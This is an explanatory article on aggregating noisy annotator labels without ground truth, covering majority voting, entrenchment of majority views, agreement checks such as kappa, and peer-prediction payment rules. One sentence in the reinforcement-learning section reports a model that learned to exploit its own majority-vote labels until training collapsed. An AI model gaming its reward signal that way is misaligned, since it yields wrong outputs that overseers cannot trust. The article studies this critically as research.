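# Learning from noisy annotator labels without ground truth, and the risk of entrenching the majority's view

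## The problem and its basic terms

Many machine-learning systems learn from labelled data, such as comments marked as abusive or not, or pairs of chatbot replies marked to show which is better. Much of this data has no ground truth, meaning no known correct labels. Developers therefore collect several labels for each item, combine them into one, and reward people or models for agreeing with the combined label. This method is inexpensive and often works, but it gives the same reward for agreeing with the majority whether the majority is right or wrong.

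Offensive-language detection is a typical case. For *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) collected judgments on 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the US election and the Black Lives Matter movement. Five people, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, marked each tweet as offensive or not offensive. All five gave the same answer on 4,535 tweets. They split four to one on 3,156 and three to two on 3,062. Three people marked "Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)" as not offensive and two marked it as offensive, and there is nowhere to look up whether it is. An ordinary sample of tweets would probably show fewer splits, because the researchers chose many tweets on which a set of automatic classifiers had disagreed.

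### Labels, rewards and entrenchment

An *annotator* is any source of a label: a person, an AI model, or a single sampled answer from a model whose answers to the same question vary. A *gold label* is trusted as correct because someone checked it independently of the annotators being judged. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) notes that gold labels often come from experts and cover only part of a dataset, and that nobody would need annotation if the truth were available for every item. Some fields may have no well-defined truth. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024), a review of the statistical methods, gives sentiment analysis and the evaluation of art as examples.

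In the tweet study, three expert linguists labelled a pool of tweets, and the ones on which all three agreed became the gold set. Each batch of five tweets contained one gold tweet. A worker who got it wrong lost the batch, and the researchers removed everyone whose accuracy on the gold tweets was below 70%. This check catches people who are not reading, but it offers little help with the Fox News tweet, since any tweet that divided the linguists stayed out of the gold set.

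An *aggregate label* is the single label that a majority vote or a statistical model computes from several annotators' labels. Some researchers call it a "silver label" to distinguish it from a gold label. An *agreement reward* is any payment, score or training signal that rises when an answer matches the aggregate label or another annotator's answer.

*Entrenchment* occurs when the agreement reward itself increases the majority answer's share or weight, without new evidence that the answer is right. Suppose the two people who objected to the Fox News tweet read the rest of the conversation, see that it was a joke, and change their minds. This is not entrenchment, because they had new evidence. It is entrenchment if they change their answers because they were losing money by disagreeing. The vote is five to nothing in both cases, so rising agreement alone does not show which has happened.

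### Four causes of disagreement

A *slip* is a momentary mistake by one annotator. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) attributes such random disagreement to temporary conditions like inattention or fatigue. For example, one annotator in the tweet collection marked a harmless line about art across the world as offensive.

An *ambiguous item* can be read in more than one way or lacks the context needed to settle its meaning. In one tweet, someone regretted not throwing "this clowns bike" off a bridge, and a stranger cannot tell whether the writer was threatening somebody or joking with a friend. Harvey and colleagues separate vague instructions from items that contain too little information because the remedies differ. A manager can rewrite vague instructions, but has to reprocess or drop the data when items lack information.

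In a *real difference of view*, annotators understand the item in the same way but judge it differently. Swearing often causes such differences, because some people take a swear word as an insult wherever it appears, while others hear it as ordinary emphasis.

A *shared mistake* is harder to detect. For example, four of five annotators may misread a slang phrase in the same way and outvote the one who knows it. If none of them knows it, they all agree on the wrong label, and there is no disagreement to investigate. Harvey and colleagues warn that annotators can agree while misinterpreting the concept or applying the same flawed assumption.

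For *Why Don’t You Do It Right?* (2023), Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues had a trained linguist assign a cause to each of 2,574 of the disputed tweets. The linguist attributed 1,699 to subjectivity, 503 to ambiguity, 360 to missing information and only 12 to sloppy work, but the gold-tweet check had already removed most careless workers. About 40% of the tweets fitted more than one category, and the counts use only the first. A second linguist classified 200 of the tweets and agreed only moderately with the first (a kappa of 0.59, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The linguists also knew nothing about the individual annotators, so they had to infer personal bias from the topic of the tweet. The scheme has no category for mistakes that annotators shared, which nobody could have counted without gold labels.

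Slips are probably more common elsewhere than 12 in 2,574. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time. Some of that inconsistency may also come from ambiguity, since a person can honestly read an unclear sentence differently on different days.

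A four-to-one split can come from any of the four causes, and a majority vote resolves it the same way each time. This works for slips, because the careless answer is outvoted. If the item is ambiguous, the vote hides the ambiguity, and if annotators hold different views, it erases the minority's. If the majority share a mistake, the vote picks the wrong answer. Misdiagnosing the cause also harms annotators. Harvey and colleagues describe managers who treated widespread low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of workers, when the task was more likely at fault.

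### The arithmetic of majority vote

The case for voting rests on a calculation. Take a question with two possible answers, one of them right. Each of five annotators is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. An *independent error* is a mistake that tells nothing about whether other annotators, or labels on other items, are wrong too. The majority is right when three, four or all five annotators are right, which has probability

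$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5.$$

The coefficients 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which annotators are right. At *p* = 0.7 the three terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the majority is right 84% of the time. At *p* = 0.4 the sum is 0.317, so the majority is right less often than a single annotator. *Crowd Labeling* (Muhammadi, Rabiee and Hosseini, 2013) gives the general formula for any odd number of annotators. With 25 annotators, the majority is right 98% of the time at *p* = 0.7 and 15% of the time at *p* = 0.4.

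The Marquis de Condorcet published the jury theorem in 1785. The modern version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) has two conditions. Each voter must be right more often than not, and whether one voter is right must be statistically independent of whether the others are. If both hold, the majority's accuracy rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. The theorem also presupposes that the question has a correct answer, so it doesn't apply where annotators differ only in their values.

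Common causes can lead annotators to make the same mistakes even when no annotator influences another. Annotators who never meet or see one another's answers still read the same instructions and the same misleading sentence, and they may have grown up with the same assumptions. Their independence is therefore easy to overestimate. A *shared error* is a mistake that many annotators make together, or that recurs in the same direction across items.

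Now suppose the annotators in the example are right 80% of the time on three quarters of the items and 40% of the time on the rest, where the wording misleads most readers. Each annotator is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of five is now right on 79% of the items instead of 84%. As the group grows without limit, the figure approaches 75% because a very large group gets every misleading item wrong, so hiring more annotators from the same population would waste money.

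The other condition, being better than chance, can fail for one class even when it holds on average. Riley (2015), in *Mechanisms for Making Accurate Decisions in Biased Crowds*, imagines three judges at a debate between Harvard students and a team of prison inmates. Each judge has a 40% chance of favouring Harvard when Harvard is better, and a 90% chance of favouring the inmates when they are better. If the two teams are equally likely to be better, each judge is right 65% of the time. The majority picks Harvard only 35% of the time when Harvard is better, but picks the inmates 97% of the time when they are better. Overall, the majority is right 66% of the time, barely more often than a single judge. For this reason, statisticians estimating an annotator's *reliability*, the probability of giving the correct label, often use a separate figure for each true class.

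### Where agreement earns a reward

Agreement rewards appear in three main settings. In one, people earn money or points for matching one another's answers. Muhammadi and colleagues describe the ESP game, in which two strangers type words for the same picture without communicating. They win only when one types a word the other has already typed. Economists and computer scientists have since designed more elaborate payment rules intended to make honest answers the most profitable.

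Developers also use annotators' labels to train classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. Developers can first combine the labels and then adjust the classifier until its predictions match the result, or they can train on all the raw labels at once while estimating each annotator's reliability. Both methods adjust the classifier based on its agreement with the annotators.

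The remaining setting is reinforcement learning on a language model, a program that generates text. In reinforcement learning, a rule gives each of the model's outputs a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm changes the model to make outputs with high rewards more likely. *TTRL* (2025) trains a model on questions without known answers, using a *majority-vote reward*. The model answers each question many times, and an answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most frequent answer and 0 otherwise.

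The risk of entrenchment comes from a feedback loop. Annotators' outputs determine the aggregate label, that label determines the reward, and the reward changes the outputs that go into the next aggregate label. The three settings differ in how much of this loop they contain.

| Setting | Outputs make the aggregate | Aggregate sets the reward | Reward changes those outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying people for agreement | Yes | Yes, through pay or points | Yes, if people adjust their answers to earn more |
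| Training a classifier on a fixed set of human labels | Yes, the human annotators' outputs | Yes, through the training signal | No, training changes only the classifier |
| Reinforcement learning on a model's own majority answer | Yes | Yes | Yes, with each training update |

A classifier trained on fixed human labels can learn the majority's mistakes and repeat them on new items, but it cannot change the votes people have already cast. The majority's influence may still grow if the method gives more weight to annotators because they sided with the majority. Once developers use the classifier to label the next batch of training data, its predictions do affect the labels used for training.

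People can do little to adapt to rewards for matching answers if they never find out which of their answers matched. The ESP game also bans certain words for each picture, including the tags that earlier players supplied, so players cannot keep winning with the same obvious word.

When a language model trains on its own majority answer, the feedback loop is complete and has no such limit. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this can go wrong. If a model gives a wrong answer in 60 samples out of 100 and the right answer in the other 40, the 60 wrong samples earn the reward. Training then makes the wrong answer more likely, and its share of the vote grows in the next round. Drawing more samples does not fix this, as *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves for questions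 with two possible answers. As the number of samples *m* rises, the chance that the sampled majority differs from the model's most probable answer falls at least as fast as exp(−2*m*γ²), where γ is the distance between that answer's probability and one half. If the most probable answer is wrong, a larger sample only makes the wrong label more certain, as it did for the annotators who were right 40% of the time.

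Even so, a complete loop does not always produce a bad result. In the *TTRL* experiments, models surpassed the majority-vote accuracy they had started from. But the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites a case in which majority-vote training helped at first, then collapsed as the model learned to exploit its own labels. One explanation for the difference, from *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026), is that a training update pools many questions, so wrong majority labels largely cancel out unless their errors push the model in the same direction.

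## Finding out whether disagreement is error or difference of view

A majority vote discards a dissenting label whether it is an error or a difference of view. Some statistical methods also give less weight to the dissenter's labels on other items, and under some payment rules the dissenter earns less. If the dissent reflects a difference of view, these penalties give the majority's view more influence for no good reason. A project team therefore needs to know whether disagreement among its annotators is mostly error before it chooses a method.

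### What a 60/40 vote leaves open

Suppose 100 people compare two chatbot replies and 60 choose the first. At least three situations could produce this result. Everyone may be answering carelessly, with a 60% chance of choosing the first reply each time. Perhaps 60 people firmly prefer the first reply and 40 firmly prefer the second. Or perhaps only 20 people have a preference, all for the first reply, and the other 80 see no difference but pick at random because the form requires a choice.

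*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous votes between two options cannot show whether disagreement comes from error or from a difference of view, however many votes a project collects. Any test that uses only these votes will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two cases. A project can tell the cases apart if it has the same people answer twice and gives them a "no preference" option.

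| Situation | Two different people disagree | One person disagrees with their own earlier answer | People who would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers carelessly | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| Two groups with firm views | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Most people see no difference | 48% | 40% | 80% |

Two different people disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 in every row. In the last row, the 80 people who pick at random contradict themselves half the time, which gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The general rule is

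$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2},$$

where the two *D* terms are the disagreement rates between different people and within the same person. To find τ, score the first reply as +1 and the second as −1, take each person's average answer over many repetitions, and compute the variance of those averages across people. With two firm groups, the averages are +1 and −1, their mean is 0.2, and τ = 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. Half of that is the full 0.48.

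The rule assumes that a person's two answers are independent, given their underlying view. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, a careless choice will look like a firm one. Asking again also detects only slips, not lasting mistakes, however long the delay. As Saravanan and colleagues note, τ includes any stable difference between people, such as a different reading of the task, and someone who misunderstood the instructions today will probably misunderstand them next week.

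### Asking the same person again

Researchers rarely run this check. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main computational linguistics archive reported it. Researchers also haven't agreed on how long to wait between the two rounds.

Some recent projects have annotators judge the same items twice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators saw some pairs of replies again after a long delay and in reverse order. They also saw pairs of identical replies, which exposed anyone who was not paying attention. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. Judgments that one reply was "slightly better" were much less stable than judgments of "much better", and the researchers used only the "much better" judgments to test their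 models.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who scored the same neutral answer about Kanye West as a role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The researchers sorted such inconsistencies by cause, such as having no real opinion and making one up on the spot. They classified only one case, about 2%, as a genuine preference that had not yet settled.

A second round can also reduce disagreement between people. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Both changed their scores most where they had originally disagreed most. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either annotator's new scores did with their own old ones. Much of the original disagreement was therefore unstable, although unusually large gaps tend to shrink on any second measurement.

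### Looking for people who disagree together

Another check compares how often each pair of annotators agrees, and it needs only one answer per person per item. Suppose the vote splits 60/40 on many items. If the cause is carelessness, the dissenters change from item to item, and any two people agree on about 52% of these items (0.6² + 0.4²). If the same 40% always oppose the same 60%, people agree on all of these items within their camp and on none across camps. The average over all pairs is still about 52%, so only a pair-by-pair table shows the camps. A project can build that table only if it records who gave each label and has enough annotators label the same items.

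The same table can identify one unusual annotator. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement fell to 39% in the round when a new annotator joined. The newcomer marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, while the two returning annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer may have misread the guidelines or have a broader idea of stigma, but the table cannot show which.

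Removing people because they disagree is risky. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three filters, including one that removed the people who agreed least with everyone else. They used two datasets whose creators had already identified the spammers by other means. One dataset had 123 people judging harmful language, 19 of them spammers. The other had 207 paid online workers giving opinions about their work, 40 of them spammers. The filters often removed honest dissenters instead of spammers, and on the opinion survey, no filter classified people more accurately than keeping everyone. Most spammers' labels looked like ordinary labels, and the spammers who could be recognised tended to repeat a fixed answer. Someone who always clicks the most common answer can easily pass an agreement filter. By keeping such spammers and removing dissenters,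 the filter can entrench the majority's view before anyone trains a model.

### Cohen's kappa

Many projects summarise agreement in one number. Raw agreement is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. If two annotators each mark a random 5% of comments as abusive, they agree on 90.5% of comments (0.95² + 0.05²) without reading any of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance:

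$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Annotators who agree only at this chance rate score 0.

Jimoh, De Wille and Nikolov (2026), in *Yor-Sarc*, had three native speakers of Yoruba mark 436 short texts as sarcastic or not. The first annotator marked 41.06% as sarcastic and the second 45.87%, and they agreed on 93.81% of the texts. Chance agreement is 0.4106 × 0.4587 + 0.5894 × 0.5413 = 0.507, so

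$$\kappa = \frac{0.938 - 0.507}{1 - 0.507} = 0.874.$$

Kappa was lower, at 0.673, for the second and third annotators, who disagreed on 69 texts. The second annotator marked 200 texts as sarcastic and the third only 135, so the second must have been the one who saw sarcasm in 67 of the 69 disputed texts. Random slips would rarely run so heavily in one direction. When Jimoh and colleagues questioned the annotators afterwards, they found that all three recognised the same signs of sarcasm but needed different amounts of evidence before calling a text sarcastic.

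Kappa compares annotators only with one another, so a high kappa does not show that their labels are correct. Two people who mark every swear word as abuse, against their instructions, can have a kappa of 1. A kappa also describes only the items and annotators it was calculated from. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists rated the suicide risk in 20 posts. Their kappas, weighted to penalise larger disagreements more, ranged from 0.94 to 0.96. The other 496 labels came from one psychiatrist, so the paper concludes only that clinicians other than the rating guide's author can apply the guide.

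Agreement on toxic language is usually lower. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) uses Krippendorff's alpha, a related coefficient for larger groups of annotators, and reports 0.56 for its own toxicity labels and 0.46 to 0.64 for three earlier datasets. Either carelessness or a real difference of view could produce these values.

### Asking for reasons

Asking annotators to explain their labels can reveal mistakes they would repeat if they only labelled the same items again. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators to decide, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether the first sentence made the second true, made it false or left the matter open, and to explain each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the same annotators judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error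 if none of the annotators who had given it endorsed their own explanation.

In one pair, newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each according to the first sentence, and could cost as much as $5 according to the second. Two annotators judged that the second sentence could be true or false, because the first gave no upper limit. A third had answered "true" and a fourth "false", and both later rejected their own reasoning.

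Of the 500 pairs, 188 (37.6%) had at least one label that its own supporters withdrew. Yet the annotators upheld 89% of the explanations, and each pair kept an average of 1.5 different labels, down from 1.76. The data contained many mistakes and many lasting differences of view. The pairs came from a collection known for disagreement, so the error rate may not be typical. The annotators also saw one another's explanations, and some may have given way to the majority rather than to a better argument.

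Annotators' reasons can also show that they are answering different questions. Zaghouani (2026), in *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up*, recalls a project in which annotators disagreed about which claims were worth fact-checking. They turned out to disagree about whether "worth checking" meant important, verifiable or likely to be believed. The project's organisers could settle that by choosing a definition, but not by taking a vote on each claim.

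### Labels vary with who is asked

Splitting labels by annotators' backgrounds shows whether dissent is concentrated in a particular group. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) cites studies that link judgments of offensiveness and toxicity to gender, race, age and region. One found that conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that annotators flag hate speech more often when it targets their own racial group. It also cites a study in which changing a simulated jury's make-up changed 14% of toxicity decisions.

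Disagreement between annotators from different backgrounds can reflect error rather than taste. People in a targeted group may recognise a coded insult that others miss, and then the majority shares the same error. Breaking labels down by background shows who disagrees but not why, so someone still has to investigate the reasons.

Labels can also differ with annotators' expertise. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) used a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between replies from six chatbots, each rated by two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed half the time, so Jha's main analysis keeps only the 2,885 comparisons on which raters agreed within each pair. On these, experts and crowdworkers gave different labels 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. In a second dataset, the creators of a chatbot test and a group of recruited experts chose opposite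 winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items.

Part of the 9.2% may be noise, because two pairs of people from the same pool would also sometimes reach opposite unanimous verdicts. Jha doesn't report how often this would happen.

Despite these differences, both pools ranked the six chatbots in the same order in both datasets. Jha warns against relying on this. Changing the pool typically moved a chatbot's win rate by about 2 percentage points, and two neighbours in the ranking were 0.8 points apart, so they had a 38% chance of swapping places. With ten chatbots spread evenly over the same range, the chance that at least one would change place is 86%, and with twenty it is above 99.9%. These projections assume that each chatbot's win rate shifts independently. A stable ranking also doesn't help a developer who trains a model on the individual labels, since the reversed ones remain in the data.

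### When the dissenter is wrong

Many tasks have a right answer, and treating all dissent as a valuable perspective would fill their data with mistakes. Zaghouani reports that in two decades of work on Arabic datasets, disagreement about grammar usually came from annotators' mistakes or unclear guidelines. Better guidelines, more training and a final decision by a reviewer worked reasonably well. The same approach worked badly for hate speech, where Arabic speakers from different countries and political backgrounds often sincerely disagreed about what was offensive. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends deciding how subjective a task is before deciding how to handle disagreement.

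Even preference tasks contain some careless or undecided answers. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of chatbot replies. Rereading was more common among annotators who agreed, while going back and forth between the replies was more common among those who disagreed. The researchers interpret this switching as indecision.

Whether a sincere, consistent dissenter is wrong can also depend on the purpose of the labels. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) contrasts a prescriptive view, in which each item has one correct label, with a descriptive view, in which several can be valid. If a website wants a filter that enforces its written rule against threats, an annotator who consistently marks all swearing as a threat is making errors. In a survey of what people find threatening, the same labels would be good data. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*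 (2021) defines noise as a mismatch between the label and the annotator's own judgment, which fits the survey but not the filter.

### What a review of 346 papers found

Munir and colleagues argue that researchers too often misread disagreement as noise. They began with 30,897 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at seven conferences on machine learning, language processing, human-computer interaction and the ethics of technology. They narrowed these to 3,043 by keyword search, to 489 by reading titles and abstracts, and to 346 by reading the full papers. Three researchers then grouped the papers into themes, which depends on their interpretation.

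Of the 346 papers in the review, 252 (72.8%) focused on the Global North and 35 (10.1%) on the Global South. Ninety-nine (28.6%) dealt mainly with subjective tasks such as judging toxicity. The review also lists the papers behind each theme, including 21 for the criticism of majority voting.

The review's central claim, argued from the papers it covers, is that majority voting silences minorities and that statistical methods which treat people as "noisy sensors" mistake differences of view for error. Its search terms included "epistemic justice" and "positionality" (how a person's social position shapes their judgment), which probably favoured papers with the same concern. The review gives good reason to check for this mistake, but it did not reanalyse any labels or count the datasets that contain it, so it does not show how common the mistake is.

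The finding about pay has similar support. Munir and colleagues describe workers in the Global South who fear losing their pay, suppress their own judgment and guess "what the requester wants". They cite three papers for this but don't estimate how many workers do it or how many labels it changes. If this is common, it undermines several of the checks above. A worker who has learned the expected answer will give it again a month later and agree with colleagues who have learned it too, which raises kappa. To detect this, a project would have to compare answers given with and without the threat of losing pay.

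## Paying annotators to agree with one another

Whether pay pushes workers towards the expected answer depends on how it is calculated. The simplest rule is a fixed bonus for matching another worker's answer. More elaborate rules, known as *peer prediction*, also score each answer against other workers' answers, but are designed to make honesty the best strategy.

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each worker, in which nobody can expect to earn more by changing strategy alone. Designers try to make honesty an equilibrium, so that a worker who expects everyone else to be honest earns most by being honest too. The same payment rule can also have equilibria in which nobody is honest.

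### A fixed bonus for matching

Suppose a project pays 5 cents whenever a worker's label matches that of one randomly chosen colleague. A worker finds the tweet about setting fire to Fox News offensive, but expects 60% of her colleagues to mark it as not offensive. By her estimate, an honest label would earn her 2 cents on average, and the opposite label would earn 3 cents. With a fixed bonus, an honest label maximizes her expected earnings only if she expects it to be the most common label among her colleagues.

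The bonus must also cover the cost of doing the work. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Pu and colleagues, 2014) gives the condition as *cε* ≥ *γ*, where *c* is the bonus, *γ* is the cost of the worker's effort, and *ε* is how much more likely she thinks a colleague is to give her answer than the next most likely one. If the effort costs her the equivalent of 1 cent and the margin *ε* is 0.25, the bonus has to be at least 4 cents. When she expects a close split, the margin shrinks and the necessary bonus grows, so a given bonus is least likely to be enough on disputed items.

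Early experiments nevertheless favoured paying for agreement. In a study described by Faltings and colleagues, Shaw, Horton and Chen tried many payment schemes on workers classifying website content and found that schemes based on agreement worked best. They concluded that workers judge more objectively when they think about how others would respond. Huang and Fu asked workers to count the nouns in a list of 30 English words and paid a bonus for matching one randomly chosen colleague. This raised accuracy more than checking the workers against gold labels did. But neither task was a hard test of paying for agreement. As Faltings and colleagues point out, the possible answers were about equally likely, so workers had no obviously popular answer to choose.

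*What Will Others Choose?* (Rao, Huang and Fu, 2013) compared pay for agreement directly with pay for accuracy. Workers marked on a floor plan where the camera had stood when a photograph was taken inside a building. The researchers told one group that their pay depended on being close to the true location, and the other group that it depended on being close to the majority of other workers' marks. After the researchers removed careless workers, the accuracy group had 41 people and the agreement group had 43, each of whom had marked five photographs. The easiest photograph showed four landmarks that also appeared on the plan, and the hardest showed none.

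The agreement group was more accurate on all five photographs, and its marks clustered more tightly on four of them. Rao and colleagues suggest that careless workers may have avoided the task when they heard that pay depended on the majority, or that the instruction may have made people think harder about which clues others would notice. The researchers had to remove similar shares of workers from both groups (9 of 50 in the accuracy group and 10 of 53 in the agreement group), which gives little support to the first explanation.

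The largest cluster of marks was usually in the correct place, so guessing the majority's answer and finding the true one led to the same spot. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what happens when the majority is wrong. The only hint comes from the hardest photograph, which showed an exit sign pointing towards an exit further on. Many workers mistook the sign for the exit. Their marks formed the largest cluster in both groups, and that cluster was larger in the agreement group. Rao and colleagues suggest that workers chose the sign because they expected others to notice it. Correct answers to this photograph were also more common in the agreement group, so paying for agreement seems to have moved workers from less popular wrong answers to both the correct answer and the most popular wrong one.

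### What happens to an expert's knowledge

An expert loses most from a fixed bonus for agreement, because colleagues cannot match an answer they do not know. *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (Waggoner and Chen, 2013) gives a numerical example, adapted here to comment moderation. In this version, 40% of comments are harmless, 35% contain a coded insult and 25% an open insult. An expert recognises every abusive comment but cannot tell whether a novice would notice the insult. The novice recognises only open insults. Each earns a bonus when their labels match.

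1. The novice starts out honest. When no open insult is visible, the comment is harmless with probability 0.40/0.75, or 53%, so the novice labels it harmless.
2. The expert sees an abusive comment. The chance that its insult is coded is 0.35/0.60, or 58%, and in that case the novice will say "harmless". The expert earns more by saying "harmless" too.
3. The expert now labels every comment harmless, so the novice does best to say "harmless" even about open insults.

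Both end up labelling everything harmless, although 60% of the comments are abusive and one of the two could have identified all of the abusive ones. Waggoner and Chen do not claim that people reason through these steps. Their general result is that a matching bonus can draw out the answer that follows from what the annotators know in common, but the bonus gives them no reason to report what only one of them knows. Such a bonus is useful when nearly everybody can answer the question, which helps explain why the ESP game collected so many good picture labels.

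### Paying more for uncommon answers

The *Peer Truth Serum* still requires a match, but it divides the bonus by how common the answer is. If a worker and a randomly chosen peer both answer *x*, the worker receives

$$\frac{c}{R(x)},$$

where *c* is a constant and *R*(*x*) is the share of answers to similar tasks that were *x*. If they do not match, the worker receives nothing.

Suppose cats appear in 5% of images. A worker thinks she sees one, but the image is blurred, and she gives a peer only a 0.4 chance of reporting a cat. With *c* = 1, her expected payments are:

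| Her report | Chance of a match | Fixed bonus | Scaled bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.05 = 8 |
| "No cat" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.95 = 0.63 |

The scaled bonus favours the truth where the fixed bonus favours lying. Under the scaled bonus, workers who see no cat have no reason to report one. If such a worker thinks a peer has a 0.03 chance of reporting a cat, the expected bonus is 0.03/0.05 = 0.6 for "cat" and 0.97/0.95 = 1.02 for "no cat".

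Honesty now requires only that seeing the cat raise the worker's estimate of a peer saying "cat" by a larger factor than her estimate of any other answer, even if she still thinks most people disagree with her. In the example, the estimate rises from 0.05 to 0.4, a factor of eight. Faltings and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, provided that *R* matches what workers believed before they looked and that the bonus is large enough to cover their effort. This can fail if *R* is wrong. If the project assumed that half of all images contain cats, "cat" would be worth 0.8 and "no cat" 1.2, so the worker would again earn more by lying.

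The scaled bonus protects an answer that is uncommon across the dataset, but not a correct answer to an item that most people get wrong. For example, a worker may recognise a fox in a picture but expect 70% of her peers to mistake it for a cat, a rare label in the dataset. Under a fixed bonus, she expects to earn 0.7 for answering "cat" and 0.3 for answering "fox". Under the scaled bonus, she expects 14 for "cat" and 0.32 for "fox". The scaled bonus therefore gives workers a much stronger incentive to answer wrongly when the common mistake is a rare label.

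### An experiment with a false hint

Faltings and colleagues tested the scaled bonus by giving some workers a misleading number. Workers counted the cameras, camcorders, binoculars and phones in a photograph of a crowd, where the correct total was 34. Some first read that earlier data showed an average of 60 devices per image, others read that the average was 34, and others read no number. The researchers ran 14 combinations of hint and payment, each in two batches of 50 tasks, and discarded the answers of anyone who had already counted the same image.

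Each scheme offered about 5 cents. Workers without a bonus received a flat 5 cents. The fixed scheme paid 1 cent, plus 4 cents if a worker's count came within one of another worker's. The scaled scheme also paid 1 cent plus a bonus for matching, but the bonus was 1 cent for a match close to the "current average count" and 6 cents for a match anywhere else. The researchers chose these bonuses because they assumed that an answer near the suggested number was six times as likely as one in any other range.

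The results are distances between the workers' average count and the true one:

| Bonus | No number given | Told 60 | Told 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.07 | 5.63 | 2.94 |
| For a "reasonable count" | 2.25 | 6.66 | 9.10 |
| Fixed, for matching | 0.35 | 3.34 | 2.42 |
| Scaled, for matching | Not tested | 0.80 | 2.17 |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | 7.23 | 11.74 | 8.16 |

Among workers told 60, the scaled bonus cut the error from 5.63 to 0.80, a statistically significant drop (*p* = 0.0088). A fixed bonus should in theory have encouraged everyone to stay near 60, but the error fell to 3.34, which could be chance (*p* = 0.13). Paying for agreement therefore did not visibly entrench the false number, perhaps because the bonus also made people count more carefully. The difference between the scaled and fixed bonuses narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.062), so the evidence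 that the scaled bonus beats every alternative is weaker than the table suggests.

The size of the improvement also depends on the comparison group. Workers told 60 who were paid a flat 1 cent with no bonus had an error of 2.84, about half the error of those paid a flat 5 cents. That is still well above 0.80, but the difference between the two flat payments shows how much the results vary for reasons unrelated to agreement.

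The experimenters also knew which way the workers were biased, because they had planted the bias. Their payment rule in effect encouraged workers to look for matches away from the average. People working with real data would rarely know the direction of the bias. Reassuringly, the scaled bonus did no measurable harm when the suggested number was correct, even though it then paid less for answers near the truth. Averaging could hide some harm, however, because counts that were too high and too low would cancel out.

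### Learning the common answers from the data

A later version of the rule, from *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum* (Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca, 2016), does not require knowing the bias beforehand. It calculates *R* from the answers workers give across a batch of similar tasks. It also subtracts a constant, so that a match on *x* earns 1/*R*(*x*) − 1 and a mismatch costs 1.

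In their example, four workers answer each of ten tasks by choosing *a*, *b*, *c* or *d*. The 40 answers contain 20 *a*'s, 12 *b*'s, 4 *c*'s and 4 *d*'s, so the shares are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Another worker who always answers *a* without reading the task matches a peer half the time. She gains 1 for each match and loses 1 for each mismatch, so she earns nothing on average. Always answering *d* also earns nothing on average, because she would gain 9 one time in ten and lose 1 the other nine times.

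A worker who does the task can expect to earn more than one who doesn't. When the correct answer is *a*, 75% of the answers are *a*, 10% are *b*, 10% are *c* and 5% are *d*. Her expected payment is 0.75/0.5 − 1 = 0.5 for reporting *a*, −0.67 for *b*, 0 for *c* and −0.5 for *d*, so only the honest report has a positive expected payment.

Recalculating *R* from the batch also removes one way to cheat. Under the original rule, with *R* fixed at 5% for cats, workers who agreed to answer "cat" every time would each earn 20 per image. If *R* comes from their own answers, it rises to 1 and the payment falls to 1/1 − 1 = 0. But the change does not help the worker who recognised the fox. Her peers made their mistake on only one image, so their answer is still surprisingly common there, and she still earns more by giving it too.

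### Asking workers to predict the others

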